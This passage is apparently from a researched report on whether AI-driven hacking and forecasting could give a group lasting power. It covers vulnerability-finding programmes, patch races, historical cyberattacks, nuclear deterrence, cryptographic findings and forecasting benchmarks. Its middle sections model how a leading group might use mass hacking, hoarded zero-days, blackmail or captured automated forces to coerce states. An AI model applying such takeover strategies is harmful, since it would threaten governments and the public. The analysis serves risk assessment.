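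In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and another access programme into three tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users. In December the two companies also restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography. These restrictions make it harder for criminals to obtain the tools, but they also let the companies choose who can defend themselves first.

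Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that it scanned more than 1,000 projects and identified 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 serious ones. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and judged more than 90 per cent genuine.

Repairs have been much slower. People must confirm and report each finding, then write and release a patch, and Anthropic describes the human capacity for this work as the bottleneck. The table combines the company's figures for 22 May, quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), with those it published on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

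| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck considers the results disappointing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, while Anthropic counts 629 fixes. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while Anthropic counts every flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to its report. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products.

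VulnCheck also found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the danger is smaller than Anthropic suggested. But Glasswing is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them, so the number would also be low if the programme were successful. Judging the danger would require an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had not reported them.

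A stronger criticism is that poor reports waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are genuine covers only the roughly 17 per cent that outside firms have checked. Some projects asked for unchecked findings, which left their maintainers with more of the checking.

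Large software makers have more staff to cope with the reports. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

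### The race to install fixes

A patch protects only people who install it, and publishing one alerts attackers to the flaw. In its 2024 study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mass exploitation typically began within about five days.

If the share of unpatched systems halves every *h* days, the share still exposed after *t* days is 0.5^(t/h). If *h* is 55 days, attackers who start after five days find 94 per cent of systems still exposed. If AI let them start after one day, they would find 99 per cent exposed. Organisations already patch so slowly that attackers gain little by starting sooner. Cutting *h* to two days would reduce exposure after five days to 18 per cent. The NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems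 to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

AI could speed up the installation of patches too, but defenders have to be more careful than attackers because a faulty patch might take a hospital's records offline, while a failed attack costs a few dollars. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, partly because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

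The security writer Bruce Schneier was more optimistic about the long run. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he argued that developers would eventually use AI to remove flaws before releasing their software. The danger would come during the transition, while older systems were still in use. Some of those systems, such as factory controllers and medical devices, stay in service for decades, and their makers may no longer exist to patch them.

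Glasswing gave defenders a head start of a few months. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges, though neither model could complete the hardest range. So about seven months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking ability of its successor. By then, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

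The leading group could instead keep the flaws it found secret and save them for later attacks. But other people would gradually find and fix some of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report it first. Changes in record-keeping may explain part of the jump. Still, if rivals were about six months behind, the group would have to use many of its secret flaws within that time or find new ones faster than others fixed the old ones.

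## Whether break-ins give lasting power over others

A break-in gives an intruder leverage only if it lets them threaten or withhold something, and the leverage lasts only until the victim recovers or finds an alternative. Being able to read a ministry's email, for example, does not by itself give an intruder control of the ministry. Hackers have stolen money and secrets, sabotaged machinery, blackmailed people and disabled weapons, but the political effects have usually been much smaller than the damage.

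### Stolen money

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money gave North Korea no hold over Bybit or anyone else. Bybit borrowed enough within days to cover its customers' losses and stayed in business. The money was still valuable to a government that sanctions had cut off from ordinary finance. It equalled about 5 per cent of North Korea's annual output, which is probably below $30 billion, and United Nations experts have reported that such thefts help pay for the country's nuclear weapons and missiles.

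The leading group would need 40 thefts of this size a year to match the $60 billion that superior trading might earn. Banks hold far more money than cryptocurrency exchanges, but they can often stop or reverse a transfer. In 2016 hackers ordered payments of nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, but got away with only $81 million because other banks blocked or recovered most of the rest.

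### Stolen secrets

In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update. The hackers then explored the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and nobody noticed for months. The United States responded by imposing sanctions and expelling ten Russian diplomats. Russia may have learned a great deal, but there is no public sign that it won any concession.

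Secrets can win concessions for a negotiator who already has something to bargain with. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States had leverage because it could afford to build more ships than Japan. The Americans wanted Japan to accept six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, and Japan asked for seven. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo allowed its delegates to settle for six if they had to, so the Americans held out and got six.

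Even decades of reading other governments' messages had limited effects. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA could read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, yet Iran held the American hostages for 444 days.

Stealing an AI model can help a rival catch up, but the group with the best model has the least to gain from it. The leading group would benefit more from reading its closest rival's research plans to learn how much of its lead remained.

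### Sabotage

Most analysts believe that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet, a program that destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant in 2009 and 2010. Stuxnet delayed Iran's enrichment work by an estimated few months to two years. Iran replaced the machines and had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013. It accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiation.

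NotPetya did far more damage but achieved less. In June 2017 Russian military hackers spread this program through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers across Ukraine, then reached companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion, but Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia.

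### Blackmail and coercion

In 2014 hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures, published its private emails and demanded that it drop *The Interview*, a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. They also threatened violence against cinemas. The big chains refused to show the film and Sony cancelled its release, but within a week Sony released it online and in about 300 independent cinemas. Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, used the case to examine whether hackers can make an adversary comply. The case is weak evidence that they can, because the concession was brief and the cinemas feared violence.

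Criminals do better when they ask only for money. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, paid $4.4 million to hackers who had locked its files. The ransom was small compared with the cost of a long shutdown. Costa Rica's government refused to pay the criminal group Conti in 2022, although the hackers had disrupted about 30 public bodies. Conti raised its demand from $10 million to $20 million and urged citizens to overthrow the government. The government declared an emergency and rebuilt its systems. A victim will rarely give up more than recovery would cost, and control over policy is worth much more to a government than $20 million.

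Blackmail could give more lasting power over individuals. An AI could read millions of stolen messages and find the few that a particular judge, general or journalist would want to hide. Changing a password doesn't delete the copies a thief has already made, and the victim has a reason to keep quiet. Some victims would still resist. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms with an anonymous letter urging him to kill himself, but he kept campaigning.

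Large-scale blackmail would also be hard to keep secret. If each victim had an independent 5 per cent chance of going to the police, a scheme with ten victims would have a 60 per cent chance of staying secret (0.95¹⁰). With 200 victims, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. Someone who could blackmail ten well-placed people might therefore have more lasting influence than someone who tried to blackmail a whole parliament.

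### Weapons

The United States used hacking to interfere with the guidance and control systems of North Korean missiles around the time of test launches. According to a study for the Cato Institute, these operations failed to halt the weapons programme but showed what American hackers could do without provoking escalation. Several North Korean missiles failed in 2016, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures hacking caused. In July 2017 North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile.

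Russia disabled military equipment more successfully in February 2022. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine, its hackers knocked out tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces used. The attack also cut remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Ukrainian forces switched to other communications, including Starlink terminals that began to arrive within days, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

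Seizing weapons would be more useful to an attacker than disabling them, but most of today's tanks need a crew, so a hacker cannot drive them. Robots and drones that need no crew would remove that obstacle. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so hackers might need to capture only a fraction of an automated army.

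### Why cyber attacks coerce poorly

Compellence means using a threat to make someone change what they are already doing. *Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviewed states' attempts to coerce others by hacking between 2000 and 2014. Espionage and disruption produced no observable change in the target's behaviour in the near term. Attacks that degraded the target's systems occasionally won concessions, usually for the United States. The United States could also threaten sanctions and air strikes, so those concessions may be only partly due to hacking.

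The record could be misleading, because a government that gave in to a secret threat would want to hide that it had, and the attacker might too. But theory also gives good reasons to expect such threats to succeed rarely. A country can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, whereas an intruder who proves they have access helps the victim find the break-in. The victim can then revoke stolen credentials, patch the flaws and remove the malicious software, as the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explained in Lawfare. If the intruder offers no proof, the victim may not believe the threat.

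Maschmeyer (2021) argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* that hackers also face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. They have to learn how a system works before they can manipulate it, which takes time. If they hurry, they are likely to do less damage or cause unintended effects. Stuxnet damaged its intended target but took years to prepare. NotPetya caused enormous damage, some of it in Russia. Maschmeyer's study of the Russia-Ukraine conflict found that these constraints left cyber operations with limited strategic value.

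Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations can serve many purposes but tend to work less well as the goal becomes more important and urgent. That would be a serious problem for anyone seeking domination, since few goals are more important or more likely to provoke resistance.

Some of the slowness may come from the attackers' bureaucracy. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the American military's Cyber Command takes weeks or months to carry out operations that could take hours, because it inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If so, the trade-off is less severe than past operations suggest, and an organisation built around fast AI agents might largely avoid its limit on speed.

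Victims can also respond to a cyber attack by other means, including military force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that hacking is a poor way to escalate a conflict. This is reassuring about the risk of war, but it also means that a hacker with no other weapons could do little in response to an air strike.

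Coercion also requires a believable promise to stop once the victim complies. Everyone can see an army withdraw across a border, but a hacker who promises to leave a network might keep a hidden way back in. A victim who gives in may therefore still have to rebuild the whole network.

### Attacking everywhere at once

These arguments come from a time when skilled hackers were scarce and a lost way in could take months to replace. Suppose instead that a group breaks into *g* new systems a day, and defenders find and remove it from a fraction *d* of the systems it holds. The number it holds settles at

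g/d

If the group breaks into 100 systems a day and defenders clear 2 per cent of its holdings a day, its holdings level off at 5,000 systems. If it then makes a public threat and alarmed defenders start to clear 20 per cent a day, its holdings shrink to 500 unless it can break into 1,000 new systems a day. No human team could speed up tenfold overnight, but a company with spare compute could start thousands more agents.

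The group could also prove its ability by revealing one secret flaw, or zero-day, and keeping the rest. An article in War on the Rocks explores how states might use zero-days to impose their will, while acknowledging that most cyber attacks do not involve them. Revealing one would use up half the group's arsenal if it had only two, but it would lose little if it had a thousand. So the argument that revealing access destroys it could become much weaker if the group had many zero-days.

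A single patch can still close thousands of ways in at once. Victims can also disconnect their most important systems and fall back on paper, telephones and manual controls. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand. A society that has automated more of its work would find it harder to fall back on manual methods.

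A group would probably have less control over its attacks as it launched more of them. AI can already break into a realistic simulated network in less than a day, but it cannot rehearse on an exact copy of every real one. If each of 10,000 attacks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading beyond its target, about ten would do so on average. They might hit the group's own suppliers, or a country it had hoped to keep neutral.

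Retaliation would also become a bigger problem, because countries that might ignore an attack on one of them would all have a reason to cooperate if everyone were attacked. They could target the group's leaders and the buildings, electricity and cooling that its data centres need. Police could arrest the executives of a private company even if its agents controlled many foreign networks. A government with a large army would be much safer from retaliation, so mass hacking is more dangerous when a state does it.

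Hacking could still be decisive if the group needed only a short period of confusion. Suppose the group paralysed a government's communications for three days while troops occupied the capital. By the time engineers repaired the network, the troops would be in charge. The lasting power would come from the troops, but they might not have succeeded without the hackers.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

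Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender both use AI to look for them. Each has an independent chance *p* of finding any one flaw. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number on average

100p(1 − p)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
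| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

A 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describes how, as attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker gains ground at first and then loses it. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender becomes reasonably safe only when it misses very few.

Once attacker and defender are both good at finding flaws, improving the defender matters more than improving the attacker. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of 100 flaws and the defender finds 90 per cent, about 9.9 are known only to the attacker. Giving the defender an equally good model reduces this to about one. If the attacker becomes perfect and the defender doesn't improve, it rises only to 10. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access to the best models, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

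The calculation makes some doubtful assumptions. Attackers and defenders tend to find the same easy flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer that defenders don't know about. But defenders have to install their fixes, programmers keep adding new flaws, and a patch does not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor. Defenders might therefore gain the advantage in well-maintained software long before they gain it in the average hospital's systems.

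Companies and governments expect the transition to be dangerous. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in a letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They wrote that organisations had only months to prepare, but also that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Some signatories sell security products, but Western intelligence officials, who do not, gave a similar timetable in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

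### Could hacking defeat nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to strike back even after the worst attack an enemy can make. To remove that ability, hackers would have to disable almost every weapon that could reach the attacker's cities. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and hackers have an independent 95 per cent chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all ten is about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one still works, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

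A flaw that all the submarines shared could make total success more likely. But the attacker could not test it on the whole fleet beforehand, and would risk losing its own cities if the attack failed. Submarines on patrol also communicate little. Hackers could not delete the orders that each British submarine carries in a safe, because they are in a letter handwritten by the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

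Losing contact with missiles does not necessarily prevent their launch. In October 2010 a hardware fault cut normal communications between an American base in Wyoming and 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The Air Force said it could still have launched them by sending the command from an aircraft.

Espionage may threaten deterrence more than sabotage does. A country with a few dozen missiles on trucks relies on hiding them, and stolen location data could let an enemy destroy most of them with conventional weapons. North Korea would be much more vulnerable to this than Russia or the United States, which have thousands of warheads spread across submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles. A much more capable AI might eventually combine hacking, surveillance and missile defence well enough to threaten even a large arsenal, but hacking would be only one part of that attack.

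Hacking could also start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the American warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked with radar stations and found no sign of missiles. An intruder in a warning system might cause a similar alarm by accident, perhaps during a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it. The United States said in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command systems. A state that feared that hackers could cut its communications might also let lower-ranking officers launch missiles. Nuclear deterrence would still protect that state from conquest, but the risk of a mistaken launch would be greater.

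### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

Events in late 2026 showed how a government reacts when private companies acquire a capability it regards as its own. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the American standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

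AI turned out to be good at attacking such problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. But according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were privately telling the American government that progress was faster than anyone had expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

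On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. A joint statement from the NSA, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and CISA, which helps protect civilian infrastructure, said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the move. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer as saying that such a warning was quite rare.

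Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or disclosed how serious the weaknesses are.

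The companies did not mention a research pause in their statement. But two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. According to the Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at important findings. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputed accounts that it had requested a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

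If the reports are accurate, a government moved to control a dangerous capability within months, before the companies had used it against anyone. That supports the view that states will not let a private company keep a decisive weapon. But the government relied heavily on the companies to report the weaknesses they had found, and a company that wanted to use them would have kept quiet. The NSA has some other ways of finding out. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

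A first look would also move the advantage from the companies to the NSA, which could use a weakness to spy before anyone fixed it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. As Soghoian understands it, experts who have learned the details are sworn to secrecy. The public therefore depends on advice from an agency that has an interest in some codes remaining breakable.

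Neither the companies nor the NSA can expect to keep such knowledge to themselves for long. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, a large part of the American lead over Chinese models.

The weaknesses will also lose much of their value as organisations adopt new encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Many other organisations will take longer, and new encryption cannot protect messages that spies have already copied.

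## What better forecasts are worth, and how good AI is at making them

A negotiator can learn from stolen messages what the other side has already decided. With good enough forecasts, the negotiator could also learn what the other side was about to decide, without a break-in that someone could discover. But a forecast has an effect only when someone acts on it, so its value depends heavily on what its owner can do.

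### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast states how likely something is, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. One dry day wouldn't prove that forecast wrong, but if a forecaster says 70 per cent on a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them. A forecaster whose probabilities match how often things happen is well calibrated. Calibration alone isn't worth much, though. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone could say 50 per cent every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather.

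The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average, over all forecasts, of

(f − o)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% every day | 0.25 |
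| Ben | 80% on five days, four of them wet, and 20% on the other five, one of them wet | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% whenever Ben says 80%, and 0% whenever Ben says 20% | 0.20 |

Ben and Carla expect rain on the same days. Carla's certainty helps her a little on the eight days they get right, but hurts her much more on the two they get wrong.

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking which came true. The experts did barely better than random guessing, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later found a small group of people who were good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters, and they have become the standard for judging AI forecasts.

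### AI against the best humans

The most closely watched comparison is ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). All its questions are about future outcomes, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Half concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet or vote on one-off events.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier) × 100, on which Anna would score 50 and Ben 60. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models without special preparation score just over 61. Perfect forecasts would score 100, so superforecasters and AI systems are all still closer to Anna's score than to the maximum.

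AI reached superforecasters' level slightly sooner than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026 several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and asks several models for a forecast. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

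Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the humans had made all their forecasts in a single round in 2024. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with stay the same. The humans and AI systems also answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

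The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of the ten best bots. It scores the two teams against each other using the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did.

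Metaculus reported that the bots scored −20 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the spring of 2026, on 99 questions. In the summer they scored −0.26, a gap that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes as far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12, so adding more bots didn't help. In the spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

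Most AI forecasters also rely on human crowds. ForecastBench includes the recent market price in its market questions, so a forecaster could do fairly well by copying it. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying would score 70.9 on those questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, seemed to beat it. With so many entries, two could have done so by chance, but that explanation is less convincing because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

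ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lacked the specialised systems' tools, scored 51.5 when they were not shown the market price, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. This matters for anyone who hopes to use AI to make forecasts about secret plans, because there will be no market price to give it.

AI's clearest advantage for now is cost. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the startup FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7 per cent chance, for $8. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 each, a government could buy a million AI forecasts for $8 million.

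The two systems' similar answers also suggest that nobody has much of a lead. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Hurricanes

AI has a clear lead over human experts in predicting where hurricanes will go. By early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead. Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model had done better at most time ranges for the second year running.

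When Hurricane Isaias formed in early October, conventional models pointed towards south-eastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would strike the western Florida Panhandle. It came ashore there, near Destin, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. An improvement of that size usually takes about a decade. The model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute, so forecasters can run 1,000 versions of each storm to look for rare but dangerous outcomes.

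Its lead doesn't extend to wind strength, where the model only matched the official forecast in 2026. Its predictions can also swing from one run to the next, as they did at first for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. Human forecasters prefer to adjust gradually, since officials cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Lowry notes that another AI model, a European one, predicted the strength of storms in 2025 less accurately than simple historical averages would have.

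Weather is unusually well suited to AI forecasting. DeepMind trained its model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The laws of physics stay the same from year to year, new results arrive every few hours, and predicting a hurricane's path doesn't change it.

### What an edge is worth

Suppose a contract on a prediction market costs 50 cents and pays $1 if some event happens. The market price implies a 50 per cent chance, but the AI knows that the true chance is 60 per cent. It could bet everything each time, which would maximise its average winnings, but it would almost certainly go broke. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. If *p* is the true chance of winning and *s* is the share of its money that the AI bets each time, its money grows at an average rate per bet of

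p ln(1 + s) + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This is highest when *s* is 2*p* − 1. With *p* at 60 per cent, the AI should bet 20 per cent of its money each time. Its total then grows by about 2 per cent per bet and doubles in about 35 bets.

| True chance, at a price of 50% | Best stake | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.02% | 3,466 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | 139 |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 35 |
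| 70% | 40% | 8.6% | 9 |

Growth rises roughly with the square of the edge, so an edge five times as large makes growth about 25 times as fast. Even valuable edges can look tiny in a forecasting contest. In the 60 per cent example, the AI's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the market's is 0.25.

Overconfidence can destroy these gains. If the AI believes the chance is 60 per cent when it is really 55, it will still bet 20 per cent of its money, and its expected growth will fall to about zero. If it bet 40 per cent of its money each time, it would slowly lose money even if the chance really were 60 per cent. A trader therefore needs to be well calibrated as well as better informed than the market.

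Small sums can grow very large this way. The founder of a forecasting startup told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, the exchange where six frontier models lost money in an earlier experiment. If the money grew by about 2 per cent per bet, that would take about 544 bets, or fewer than three a day. The founder didn't expect to repeat this and reach $200 billion, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems had started competing for the rest. Kelly's formula also assumes that a bet of any size leaves the price unchanged, which stops being true as the bettor gets richer and places larger bets.

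People find even the simplest version of this game hard. In a 2016 experiment, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it landed heads 60 per cent of the time. More than a quarter lost everything, and about two thirds bet on tails at least once.

Haghani, a co-founder of Long-Term Capital Management, then ran a harder test with James White, which they described in *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024). They gave 118 young people with financial training $50 each and showed them *Wall Street Journal* front pages from 15 past days, with the market prices blacked out. The players could trade American shares and government bonds with borrowed money, as if they had seen each page a day before it was published.

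They did barely better than chance, picking the right direction on about 51.5 per cent of their trades. Roughly half lost money, and one in six went bust. The average gain was about 3 per cent. News of strong job growth might send shares up because companies are doing well, or down because interest rates may rise, depending on what investors had already expected.

Haghani and White also tried the game on five very experienced traders. All five made money, and on average they more than doubled their stake. They varied the size of their bets a great deal and often stayed out of the market when the news was ambiguous. An AI could learn this discipline, and a computer can easily apply Kelly's formula. But even with the next day's news, these traders were right about prices only about 63 per cent of the time.

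### Chaos and missing facts

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to stay near the level of trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that the remaining errors come mostly from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove. The results so far fit both their prediction and the view that AI has only just caught up and will keep improving. Another year of forecasting tournaments should help show which is right.

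One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. If an error doubles every *D* days, a forecast stays useful for about

D × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If a forecast's errors double every two days and start at a hundredth of the size that would make it useless, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would add only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts to a few weeks, however good the measurements are.

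DeepMind gained a day because older models were still well short of this limit. The gain came from a better model, since DeepMind's system needed far coarser data than conventional high-resolution models use. Averages also remain predictable despite chaos. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

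Small events can also change the course of human affairs, somewhat as they do in chaotic systems. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. A good analyst might have judged a European war likely within a decade, but predicting that it would start that summer would have required knowing which way the driver would turn.

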